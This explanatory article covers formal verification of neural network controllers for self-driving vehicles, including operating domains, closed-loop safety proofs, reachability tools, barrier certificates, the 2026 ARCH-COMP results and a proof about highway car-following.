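# Verifying neural network controllers for self-driving vehicles in different operating domains

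## What is being proved, and what is an operating domain?

A neural network controller is a trained network that outputs driving commands, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. Engineers adjust its thousands or millions of numerical weights until it drives well on examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. Nobody can tell what the vehicle will do in a new situation just by reading those weights. Verification attempts to prove mathematically that a property, such as the car never leaving its lane, holds for every case in a stated set.

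Every proof that a controller is safe holds only under particular conditions, since a car that stops in time on dry asphalt may not stop in time on ice. These conditions are the kind of road, the range of speeds, the sensor, the weather and the behaviour of other traffic. Together they make up the operating domain, which a researcher has to define mathematically before starting a proof.

### The closed loop

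A controller acts in a cycle. The sensor takes a measurement, the network turns it into a command, the vehicle moves, and the sensor measures the new situation. Engineers call this a closed loop, because every command changes what the network receives next. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write one turn of the cycle as

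$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\ g(h(s(x_t, e))))$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the vehicle at step $t$, such as its position and heading, and $e$ is its surroundings, such as light, road surface and lane markings. The sensor function $s$ turns both into an image. From the image, the network $h$ estimates the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. A control program $g$ turns the estimate into a steering angle, and the vehicle dynamics $f$ give the next state. In this lane-keeping car, only $h$ is a network, and $g$ is a conventional steering formula. Other designs use a single network to turn measurements directly into commands.

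How hard it is to write down $s$ depends on the network's input. The highway controller in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) takes as input the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others, and chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. Because this input is already the state, the sensor needs no formula.

Modeling a laser scanner, or LiDAR, takes some geometry. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small racing car that drives through corridors. Its network receives the distance to the nearest wall along each of several dozen laser rays. Each distance follows from the car's position and heading by trigonometry, but when a ray is almost parallel to a wall, a slight uncertainty in heading becomes a large uncertainty in distance.

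Controllers that use cameras are hard to verify, because no one has a usable formula for calculating the brightness of every pixel from the car's position, the weather and the time of day. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained networks to steer from the pixels of a front camera in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, a study done entirely in a driving simulator.

### Operating domain, scenario and training data

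The standards call an operating domain an operational design domain, or ODD. *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, defines it as the operating conditions a system is specifically designed for. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example is a vehicle designed to drive only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route.

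ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), has much the same definition and adds a scheme for describing a domain. Scenery covers what stays in place: the type of road, its geometry, lanes, surface, edges, signs and junctions. Environmental conditions cover wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, at which the system does the whole driving task but only inside its domain, whereas a level 5 system would have no such limit.

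ISO distinguishes the operating domain from the target operational domain, which is where the vehicle will actually drive, and concedes that no practical definition will cover every attribute or occurrence there. A proof can only use the written definition, so it doesn't cover anything the definition omits.

A scenario is much narrower than a domain. "A dry motorway in daylight, up to 130 km/h" describes a domain, while "a truck pulls in 20 metres ahead at 90 km/h and then brakes" describes a scenario, because it specifies an event and how another road user behaves. One domain contains an unlimited number of scenarios, and ISO wants test engineers to use the domain definition to decide whether a given scenario lies inside it, outside it or on its boundary.

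The training data are what the network learned from, whereas the operating domain specifies where it has to work, and each can include conditions that the other doesn't. Ghalan and colleagues trained a small steering network only in clear weather, then certified it for fog on a simulated highway. They used bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range that its output cannot leave. "Certified" here means that the computed steering error stayed within the stated limit, not that a regulator approved the network. The network also kept its lane when they drove it in that fog, but it left the lane at night, another condition absent from its training.

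### The safety claim

With these pieces one can state exactly what a verifier tries to prove. Write $N$ for the network and $w_t$ for what the surroundings do at step $t$, whether that is another car's braking or the thickness of the fog. The claim is

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall w \in W,\ \forall t \le T:\ x_t \notin U, \quad \text{where } x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\ N(s(x_t, w_t)),\ w_t)$$

This means that for every starting state in $X_0$ and every permitted behaviour of the surroundings in $W$, the vehicle stays out of the unsafe set $U$ at every time up to the horizon $T$. Hsieh and colleagues state a version in which the surroundings stay fixed during a drive. Prebet and colleagues let another car change its acceleration at any moment, so $w$ has a time index here.

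Five parts of this claim depend on the operating domain: the starting states $X_0$, the vehicle dynamics $f$, the sensor model $s$, the behaviour of the surroundings $W$ and the unsafe set $U$. The table specifies them for a highway, following the model of Prebet and colleagues, and for a city, following the simulated urban road of Ghalan and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | Following a car on a dry highway | Keeping a lane on a city road at night |
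|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Gap of at least one car length, and still at least that if both cars brake to a stop | 133 recorded camera positions along one lap, intersections left out |
| Vehicle dynamics | Straight-line motion, a guaranteed minimum braking force, a longest reaction time | Steering at a constant 20 mph, with an error that persists for 1.85 seconds |
| Sensor model | Exact positions and speeds | At each position, every blend between a clear image and a night image |
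| Behaviour of the surroundings | The other car accelerates or brakes as it likes within fixed limits, and never reverses | Night effect of any strength from none to full, separately at each position; no other traffic |
| Unsafe set | Distance between the cars below one car length | Vehicle centre more than 0.67 metres from the lane centre |

The sideways distance in the last row is the cross-track error. Its limit is 0.668 metres, the space left on each side when a car 2.164 metres wide is centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide.

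The highway column is more complete than the city column. The highway model follows both cars through every cycle of the loop. The city calculation covers only images from the recorded positions, so it omits what the camera would show after the car drifted elsewhere in the lane. It also replaces the loop with an assumption about how long a steering error lasts. Ghalan and colleagues fitted the figure of 1.85 seconds to drives on their highway and then used it for the city road.

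A single attribute of the domain can change several parts of the claim at once. Rain, for example, changes the dynamics and, as a result, greatly reduces the set of allowed starting states. Prebet and colleagues leave the braking limits as symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s and its brakes guarantee a deceleration of 5 m/s². It needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. The car ahead drives at 20 m/s and might brake at 10 m/s², which would stop it in 20 metres. The starting gap must then exceed 70 metres plus a car length. If rain reduces the guaranteed braking to 3 m/s², and we cautiously assume the other car brakes as well as before, the stopping distance grows to 150 metres and the required gap to 130 metres plus a car length.

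The same arithmetic shows that a vehicle can be inside its operating domain and still be unable to avoid a collision. A gap of 40 metres is common on highways at these speeds, but if the car ahead brakes hard, no controller can prevent the collision. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, therefore treat the domain as a region in the space of vehicle states and look for a smaller safe set inside it. From any state in the safe set, some permitted control action always keeps the vehicle in the set.

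Hsieh and colleagues point out that a method able to decide whether the claim holds for any given range of surroundings would also help engineers determine the operating domain, by finding the conditions under which the system is safe. They think it unreasonable to look for such a method for camera systems, because nobody fully knows how light and road surface affect the image or the network's estimate, and they settle for a weaker problem. The idea is still useful in practice. The University of York advises developers that they may have to restrict the defined conditions further if they cannot show enough safety within them.

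### Proof and testing

A test engineer picks a starting state and a behaviour of the surroundings, runs the system and records what happens. Engineers can only do a finite number of runs, but fog can have any thickness and a gap can have any length. In an example from Ghalan and colleagues, ten strengths of a disturbance at each of 133 positions make 10<sup>133</sup> combinations, too many to drive or even sample meaningfully. Their calculation covered all of these and every strength in between in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

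Testing has the advantage that the tested vehicle contains everything the model omits. Ivanov and colleagues ran their controllers on the real racing car, and even after they had covered all reflective surfaces, only about 90% of the runs were safe. Faulty laser readings, which the model did not include, caused the crashes. The value of a proof therefore depends on the five entries in its column of the table.

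### One output or the whole loop

Some proofs concern a single network output, showing that the steering command changes by less than a fixed amount for every image in a given set. Ivanov and colleagues warn that such a result does not by itself make the vehicle safe, because small errors add up over time. A steering error $\Delta\delta$ held for $\tau$ seconds shifts a car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ sideways by about $v^2\tau^2\Delta\delta/(2L)$. For the simulated car on the city road, an error of one degree held for 1.85 seconds gives a shift of 0.79 metres, which takes the car out of its lane.

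Judging a network by single images can also reject one that drives well. A network may give a bad output for one image and a good one a fifth of a second later, and the car hardly moves off its line. When Ghalan and colleagues judged their networks by the single worst image, they rejected some that drove cleanly, so they switched to the average error along the road. A closed-loop claim accounts for the way the car's motion smooths out brief errors, but proving it takes much more computation.

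### Seven seconds, or any length of trip

Ivanov and colleagues proved their closed-loop claims for a finite horizon of seven seconds, and the proof does not cover what happens after that. In those seven seconds, the car starts somewhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, takes one corner and gets roughly to the middle of the next corridor, never coming within 0.3 metres of a wall.

An unlimited horizon requires a different kind of argument, which Prebet and colleagues introduce with a toy example. A car at position $p > 0$ must stay above zero. Its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly and gets its next turn within $\tau$ seconds. If the controller may choose only velocities for which $p + \tau v > 0$, the car is still above zero at the next turn. The same reasoning applies at every later turn, so the proof holds for a trip of any length.

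The proof covers two cars with real braking distances and shows that they never collide as long as the controller always picks a permitted action. The verifier found counterexamples, or concrete states in which the trained networks picked an action that was not permitted.

Given a safe set, we can prove that the whole control loop is safe by checking that, from every state in the set, the network's next command keeps the vehicle in the set. Nenchev and colleagues emphasize that their check looks only one step ahead, whereas the running time of methods that trace the program over many steps generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. But their check requires computing the safe set beforehand, which can also take exponential time.

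### When a proof fails

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. (Nenchev and colleagues use the word in an almost opposite sense, common in software testing, where a tool is sound if every bug it reports is real.) A sound method need not be able to prove every safe system safe, and for vehicles it usually cannot. No algorithm can determine the reachable states of every system that combines continuous motion with sudden switches. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is a simpler set that contains every state the vehicle can reach and possibly others. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the vehicle cannot reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the vehicle may still never reach any of them.

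The expression $x - x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, shows where the excess comes from. Its value is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges subtracts one range from the other and gets −1 to 1. It therefore can't prove that the value stays within a limit of 0.5, even though it does. Splitting the range into four equal pieces and treating each separately narrows the result to between −0.25 and 0.25, which is within the limit.

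Ghalan and colleagues found the same effect on a real network. When they split the range of disturbance strengths into four pieces, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, and they went on to use sixteen pieces. Exceeding the tolerance by 7% with such coarse pieces is weak evidence that the network is unsafe. A counterexample is much stronger evidence, because an engineer can replay it and watch the property fail in the model. Without one, the network may be unsafe or the calculation may be too coarse, and engineers need finer pieces, a tighter method or a search for a concrete failure to find out which.

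## How is a network controller proved safe in one fixed domain?

A controller with only two neurons is small enough to check by hand, yet a careless calculation already fails on it. Let $x$ be a measurement scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let the driving command be

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. When $x$ is negative, the second term is 0 and the command is $x+1$, which rises from 0 to 1. When $x$ is positive, the command is $(x+1) - x$, which is always 1. So the true range of the command is 0 to 1. A verifier has to establish the range of commands for networks with hundreds of neurons, and then work out where the vehicle goes.

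### Bounding the command

The simplest form of bound propagation tracks an interval for each quantity. Here $x+1$ lies between 0 and 2, so the first term does too, and the second term lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals gives −1 to 2. As with $x - x$, the calculation treats the two terms as unrelated. If the command's upper limit is 1, the proof fails.

Splitting the input at 0 tightens the bounds. On the left half, the second term is 0 and the intervals give the correct answer, 0 to 1. On the right half, the first term ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so subtracting the intervals gives 0 to 2. Cutting the right half into ten pieces narrows this to between 0.9 and 1.1, but no finite number of pieces lowers the upper bound to exactly 1.

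Carrying expressions in $x$ instead of intervals fixes this problem. On the right half, the two terms are $x+1$ and $x$, so their difference is exactly 1. On the left half, they are $x+1$ and 0, so their difference is $x+1$. Together, the halves give the true range, 0 to 1.

CROWN, a method from 2018, carries linear expressions through a whole network even where a neuron's output is not a straight line. It encloses the output between two lines. For $x$ between −1 and 1, ReLU($x$) lies below the line $(x+1)/2$ and above the line $ax$, for any slope $a$ from 0 to 1. The first term of the command needs no enclosing, since $x+1$ is never negative. Substituting the lines gives

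$$\frac{x+1}{2} \ \le\ u\ \le\ 1 + (1-a)x$$

The left side is never below 0. With $a = 0$ the right side reaches 2, and with $a = 1$ it is exactly 1, so a good choice of slope gives the true range without any splitting. A variant called α-CROWN searches for good slopes. In a larger network the bounds usually stay somewhat loose whatever the slopes, so tools also split the inputs.

Bound propagation takes a network and a range for each input, and returns limits that the output cannot exceed. It is fast, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that it can run on graphics processors and scale to very large networks. It fails when the input ranges are wide, because the two lines around each neuron lie far apart and the slack grows from layer to layer. Splitting each range into pieces reduces the slack, but the number of boxes to check multiplies with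 each input. Ten pieces per input make 100 boxes for two inputs and a million for six.

### Searching for a counterexample

Marabou, a solver released in 2019, searches for an input that breaks the property. An engineer gives it the network, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the property, for example that the command of the small controller reaches 1.1. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning 0. Once the solver fixes which neurons are active, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which are easy to solve. For $x \ge 0$ the command is 1, and for $x < 0$ it is less than 1, so the command cannot reach 1.1 in either case. These are the only cases, so the limit is proved. If the engineer had asked whether the command can reach 0.9, the solver would have returned an input such as $x = 0.5$.

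Either answer is definite, but finding it can take a long time. A network with 100 ReLU neurons has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of active and inactive neurons, about 10<sup>30</sup>. Solvers rule out most of them early, often by using bounds like those above. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and in practice the search fails when it runs out of time.

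Networks with smooth neurons are also difficult because fixing a few cases does not make them linear. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) studied the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. They proved that an algorithm can always decide such questions for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights and input ranges. For networks with more layers, their proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory.

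Marabou checks a single pass through the network. A proof about driving also needs a one-step condition, such as the safe set of Nenchev and colleagues or the permitted actions that Prebet and colleagues derive in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that move.

### Following the vehicle through the loop

A reachability tool takes in the network, the equations of motion, a starting set of states and a time horizon. At each step, it bounds the network's commands over the current set of states and computes an over-approximation of the set the vehicle can reach by the next command. The next step starts from this over-approximation, including any states the vehicle can't actually reach, which makes long horizons hard to analyze.

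Suppose a car is up to 1 metre off its line, to either side, and the network removes half of the offset $y$ in each round by commanding a shift $u = -y/2$. A tool that uses plain intervals adds a command between −0.5 and 0.5 to an offset between −1 and 1, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After five rounds it computes a possible offset of up to 7.6 metres, although the real car is within about 3 centimetres of its line.

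Taylor models avoid this error. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial and an interval that is certain to cover the difference between the polynomial and the true function. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. Multiplication works similarly, but the new interval must also cover each polynomial times the other's error. The polynomials describe the current state in terms of the starting state. In the example, if $y_0$ is the starting offset, the tool stores the offset as $y_0/2$ after one round and $y_0/32$ after five, which is exact.

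#### Verisig

The first version of Verisig, from 2019, brought a sigmoid network into this framework by means of a differential equation. For a fixed $x$, let $g(t) = \sigma(tx)$. Then

$$g(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = x\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(1) = \sigma(x)$$

Computing a neuron's output is therefore the same as solving this equation over one unit of imaginary time. Existing tools could handle systems that occasionally switch between differential equations. Verisig translated every neuron into a variable and every layer into a mode, combined the result with the vehicle's equations, and passed the combined system to one of these tools.

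Following an equation for every neuron was slow. Ivanov and colleagues (2021) instead approximated each sigmoid by a Taylor polynomial with a bound on the worst-case error. On four benchmarks, including a cruise control and the laser-guided racing car, this improved scalability about tenfold without losing precision. They also compared it with a method that replaces each sigmoid by straight-line segments and analyses the network using an optimiser. Both methods did equally well on small networks with few inputs, but the optimiser-based one became much slower and less precise as the network, the input ranges or the number of inputs grew.

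#### Where the error comes from

The error intervals in a Taylor model still grow as plain intervals do. Suppose that, in the example, the tool's approximation of the network adds an error of up to 1 centimetre in each round. The true combined effect of these errors stays below 2 centimetres, because the car halves the old errors in each round. But the tool stores the errors of the offset and of the command as separate intervals, so it adds them where they should partly cancel. The interval grows by half in each round and then gains another centimetre, reaching 1.13 metres after ten rounds.

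Shrink wrapping counters the growth of the error interval. When the interval gets too large, the tool enlarges the polynomial part slightly to cover the error, then resets the interval to zero. Later calculations can then cancel the absorbed error as they do the rest of the polynomial. Verisig 2.0 (2021) uses this technique for networks, and Le and colleagues have extended it to controllers that compute each command by solving an optimisation problem.

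An experiment by Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, shows how much such errors matter on a vehicle. A rover moves at 1 metre per second towards a goal behind a round obstacle, and a ReLU network steers it from a slightly wrong estimate of its position. They used two methods to compute the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle. One was NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets step by step, and the other was their own method, which works on a fixed grid of a million points. The set from NNV was 1.86 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. They followed NNV's documented procedure and put a new box around the set at every step, which discards relations between position and heading. A Taylor-model tool would probably have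 lost less of this information.

Strongly nonlinear motion is hard to approximate accurately even over a single step. A car's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading. For headings within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), replacing the sine with the heading gives an error of at most 0.0002. For headings within 1 radian, the error reaches 0.16, almost a thousand times as much for a range ten times as wide. A polynomial of higher degree is more accurate but has more terms, and the number of terms grows with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 3 has up to 35 terms in four variables and 455 in twelve.

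### Dividing the state space into cells

Another way to handle the loop is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and treat driving as a series of moves between them. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of this method for networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. This version works for any controller that picks from a short list of actions.

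A network verifier finds every action the network could choose in each cell. Suppose one cell covers gaps of 20 to 30 metres to the car ahead, and the network brakes below 24 metres and coasts above. The verifier returns both actions, and the method has to assume that the car might coast at 20 metres. It therefore splits the cell. The part from 25 to 30 metres has a single action, and only the part from 20 to 25 metres needs further splitting. The process stops when each cell has one action or has reached a minimum size. To make fewer calls to the verifier, Katz and colleagues first run the network at a cell's corners. If two corners give different actions, they can split the cell without calling the verifier.

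They then compute an upper limit $P(c)$ on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each cell $c$:

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c}\ \sum_i\ p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c')$$

$A_c$ is the set of possible actions in the cell. Each action has finitely many outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, and $C_i$ is the set of cells that outcome $i$ could lead to. Unsafe cells have the value 1. For example, the brakes might grip with probability 0.9, leading to a cell with value 0 or 0.1, or slip with probability 0.1, leading to a cell with value 0.2 or 1. The upper bound for braking is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The calculation always uses the worst cell and the worst action, so the true probability cannot be higher than the bound.

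The main advantage is that this method gives probabilities. Most reachability tools report only whether the reachable set touches an unsafe state, so a system fails the check even if its chance of reaching that state is one in a billion. The weakness is that the number of cells multiplies with each state variable, just as the number of input pieces does. Larger cells mean fewer of them, but they mix safe and unsafe behaviour, which makes the probability limits too high to be useful.

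### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids following the vehicle at all. It is a function $B$ of the state whose zero level forms a fence between the starting states $X_0$ and the unsafe set $U$. If $f$ now stands for the rate at which the state changes with the network in control, the certificate must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} &B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in X_0 \\ &B(x) > 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in U \\ &\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x) < 0 \ \text{ wherever } B(x) = 0 \end{aligned}$$

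The last condition means that on the fence itself the vehicle always moves inwards. It can therefore never cross, however long it drives.

A simple example is a car that always steers back towards its line. Its offset $y$ changes at the rate $-y$, it starts within 1 metre of the line, and an offset of 3 metres or more is unsafe. The function $B = y^2 - 4$ puts the fence at 2 metres. $B$ is −3 or less at the start and at least 5 in the unsafe set. On the fence, $B$ changes at the rate $2y \times (-y) = -8$, so all three conditions hold.

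For a real network, someone has to find $B$. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, did so for a simulated car that follows a straight line at constant speed. They ran random simulations and used linear programming to fit a quadratic function that decreased along all of them. They then used the solver dReal to search for a state where the function failed to decrease. If dReal found one, they simulated the car from that state, added the new run to the data and fitted the function again. If it found none, they looked for a level set of the function, an ellipse, that enclosed all starting states and no unsafe ones, and used dReal to check this as well.

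The method worked for networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons. It took an average of 55 seconds for 10 neurons and 153 seconds for 1,000. The average for 300 neurons was higher, at 746 seconds, because a few searches by dReal took unusually long. Adding neurons therefore slowed the method less than one might expect. But this car has only two state variables, its distance from the line and its heading error, and searching all states becomes much harder as variables are added.

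The procedure takes a model of the whole loop and a template for the function, and returns either a proof of safety for unlimited time or no result. If no quadratic function fits, the car may still be safe, and another template might work. The proof assumes that the network updates its command continuously, but a real controller holds each command until the next measurement.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

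Developers of closed-loop tools compare them each year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with shared benchmarks and a common server. In the 2026 round, whose results Sasaki and colleagues published in July, four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach compute reachable sets step by step. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models for the motion, and CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN. The fourth tool, immrax, also uses CROWN but assumes continuous updates.

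Three of the benchmarks resemble ground vehicles. In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly slows down, and for five seconds the distance to it must stay above 10 metres plus the distance covered in 1.4 seconds at the current speed. The unicycle is a simple car model that has to reach a small target region within ten seconds. In the navigation task, a robot has to pass an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. This task comes with two networks, one trained in the standard way on single states and the other trained on sets of states to make it easier to verify. The table lists how many seconds each tool needed for a proof.

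| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | no result |
| Navigation, standard network | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved | no result |
| Navigation, set-trained network | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |

The cruise control benchmark is easy. The car ahead starts at least 79 metres away, drives almost 2 m/s faster and brakes at only about 2 m/s². If the following car did not react and held its speed of 30.2 m/s, the gap after five seconds would still be about 67 metres, well above the required 52. A proof on this benchmark therefore shows that the network does nothing harmful in one mild scenario, but not that it brakes when it has to.

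The unicycle requires more precision, because the car reaches its target only at the last moment. The car starts in a square only 0.05 units wide and travels about ten units, but JuliaReach still had to split the starting set into 21 boxes.

Training made the largest difference. On the navigation task, CORA took about 180 times as long for the standard network as for the set-trained one, although both are the same size and do the same job. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one. A developer who wants a proof therefore has good reason to plan for it during training.

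The immrax times are not quite comparable with the rest because the tool solves a different problem. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller works when it updates every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, immrax found a run in which the same controller fails. The times also exclude the work the developers did to tune settings for each benchmark.

The tools' limits are clearer on benchmarks with other machines. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, CORA finished the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, using 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach could not find a proof. A cart that balances a pole updates its command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA proved this benchmark, and only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the full starting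 set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make this benchmark so hard for most tools.

In 2025, five tools took part, including NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The four that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same instances as before. JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time on the unicycle benchmark from 16 seconds to 7, while CORA's time on the cruise control benchmark stayed at about 3.1 seconds. The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs.

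## Is a network that follows another car on a highway safe?

The organisers of ABZ 2025, a conference on rigorous methods for designing software and systems, set researchers a common problem in which a neural network decides when a self-driving car brakes and accelerates on a simulated highway, and the car must avoid hitting others. They supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and several trained networks. Prebet and colleagues worked out and proved which actions are safe, then checked two networks of their own against that result. Each network had completed 1,000 simulated test drives without a crash, but for each network the verifier found more than ten thousand regions of situations in which it chose an unsafe action.

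### Two cars in one lane

The model has two cars on one straight lane, and the network controls the rear one. Each car is a point, and the cars collide if the points come closer than one car length, $L$. The network chooses the rear car's acceleration at least every $T$ seconds, though not at regular intervals. The rear car's brakes are sometimes stronger than their guaranteed minimum. The front car may switch between full acceleration and full braking at any moment, which makes the model much more demanding than the cruise control benchmark at ARCH-COMP.

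Prebet and colleagues wrote the model in differential dynamic logic. The central kind of statement in this logic has the form

$$\text{assumptions} \ \rightarrow\ [\,\text{program}\,]\ \text{property}$$

It means that if the assumptions hold at the start, the property holds after every possible run of the program. The program can contain differential equations for the motion and free choices, such as "pick any acceleration within the limits". Here, the program picks an acceleration for the front car, then one for the rear car, and then moves both cars. It may skip the rear car's pick if the last one was less than $T$ seconds ago. The program repeats these steps any number of times, and the property is that the points stay at least $L$ apart.

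The program lets the rear car choose any acceleration that passes a distance test, and requires it to brake if its choice fails. A proof about this program therefore covers every controller that follows this rule, whether hand-written or trained.

### The distance test

A car with speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $b$ stops after $v^2/(2b)$ metres. Let the rear car have speed $v_e$ and guaranteed braking $b_e$, and the front car speed $v_o$ and hardest possible braking $b_o$, which is at least $b_e$. Let $d$ be the distance between the two points, for example from one front bumper to the other, so the clear road between the cars is $d - L$. If both cars brake until they stand still, they end up more than a car length apart when

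$$d \ >\ L + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

The cars must also be at least $L$ apart now, because a slow car just behind a fast one would satisfy this inequality even if the two overlapped. Checking the distance now and at standstill is enough. Since the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car, the distance may grow and then shrink, but not the reverse, so it is smallest at the beginning or at the end. Hard braking by the front car is the worst case, because if it brakes less or speeds up, it is further ahead at every later moment.

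Suppose the rear car drives at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, both brake at 5 m/s², and a car is 5 metres long. The rear car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car 40, so $d$ must exceed 55 metres.

That is enough only if the rear car brakes immediately. If it chooses some other acceleration $a$, it may keep it for $T$ seconds before its next chance to brake. In that time it travels $v_eT + aT^2/2$ metres, and its speed changes to $v_e + aT$. Adding the stopping distance from the new speed and subtracting the old stopping distance gives the extra distance it needs:

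$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{b_e}\right)\left(v_e T + \frac{a T^2}{2}\right)$$

For a car that holds its speed, $a$ is 0 and the extra distance is simply $v_eT$, or 30 metres when $T$ is one second. A car that accelerates at 5 m/s² for that second needs 2 × 32.5 = 65 metres more. (When gentle braking would stop the car before its next turn, the test uses the point where it would actually stop.)

The table gives the required distance $d$ for each choice, on a dry road and on a slippery road where both cars can brake and accelerate only half as hard.

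| Rear car's choice for the next second | Dry road, 5 m/s² | Slippery road, 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 55 m | 105 m |
| Hold speed | 85 m | 135 m |
| Accelerate | 120 m | 167.5 m |

Halving the braking doubles both stopping distances, so the difference between them grows from 50 to 100 metres. The rear car still covers 30 metres while holding speed. At a distance of 100 metres, it can therefore safely hold its speed on the dry road, but on the slippery road it is already too close for any controller to guarantee safety. If only the rear car lost grip, it would need 145 metres even to brake safely.

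### Why the length of the trip does not matter

Suppose the cars in the dry-road example are 90 metres apart. The rear car may hold its speed, with 5 metres to spare. In the worst case, the front car starts braking as hard as it can at that moment. One second later, the rear car has covered 30 metres and the front car 17.5, so the gap is 77.5 metres. The front car has slowed to 15 m/s, and the rear car now needs a gap of 72.5 metres to brake safely, so it still has 5 metres to spare. Holding its speed for another second would require a gap of 102.5 metres, so it has to brake. Both cars stop with 5 metres between them.

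Any choice that passes the test leaves braking safe when the next choice is made. The states from which braking is safe therefore form a safe set, and the argument holds for trips of any length. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, checked this argument in well under a minute. The proof uses symbols instead of numbers, so it covers both columns of the table.

They also proved the mirror case, in which the controlled car is in front and another car approaches from behind. To an observer moving at the top speed, both cars appear to drive backwards and accelerating looks like braking, so the same argument applies with acceleration in place of braking. But they checked their networks only as controllers of the rear car.

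### From the proof to a condition on the network

The network gives each of its three actions a score, and the car takes the action with the highest score, or the slowest of the tied actions if there is a tie. Prebet and colleagues added the scores to their program and proved that, apart from the scores themselves, the new program can only do what the old one could, so the old program's safety guarantee also applies to the new one.

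ModelPlex, a method for turning such programs into checks on real controllers, then derives a formula in ordinary arithmetic that relates a controller's inputs to its output. When the formula holds, the proved program could have produced the same output. For the rear car, the formula reduces to the rows of the table above. Braking is always allowed, idling needs the "hold speed" distance, and accelerating needs the largest distance.

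By a theorem from an approach called VerSAILLE, the car never collides, however long it drives, if the network's choice satisfies this formula in every state of the safe set. At the speeds in the example, "brake" must have the highest score at every distance from 55 to 85 metres, and "accelerate" must not have the highest score from 85 to 120 metres.

Most network verifiers cannot check this condition because they accept only linear conditions, and the stopping distances contain squared speeds. Teuber, Platzer and a colleague built a verifier called NCubeV that handles polynomials and any combination of "and" and "or". It can also list every region of inputs in which the network breaks the condition, instead of stopping at the first. In these regions the network's output risks a crash, but whether the cars collide depends on how hard the front car brakes next.

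### When "brake" makes the car accelerate

The networks supplied with the case study could not be checked in this way. According to the specification, the command to go faster increases the car's speed. Prebet and colleagues found that in the simulator, the command raised a target speed by one step, and a separate control program adjusted the car's speed towards that target. The command to brake lowered the target by one step. If a car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" reduced the target to 15 and the car accelerated. Similarly, "faster" could slow the car down.

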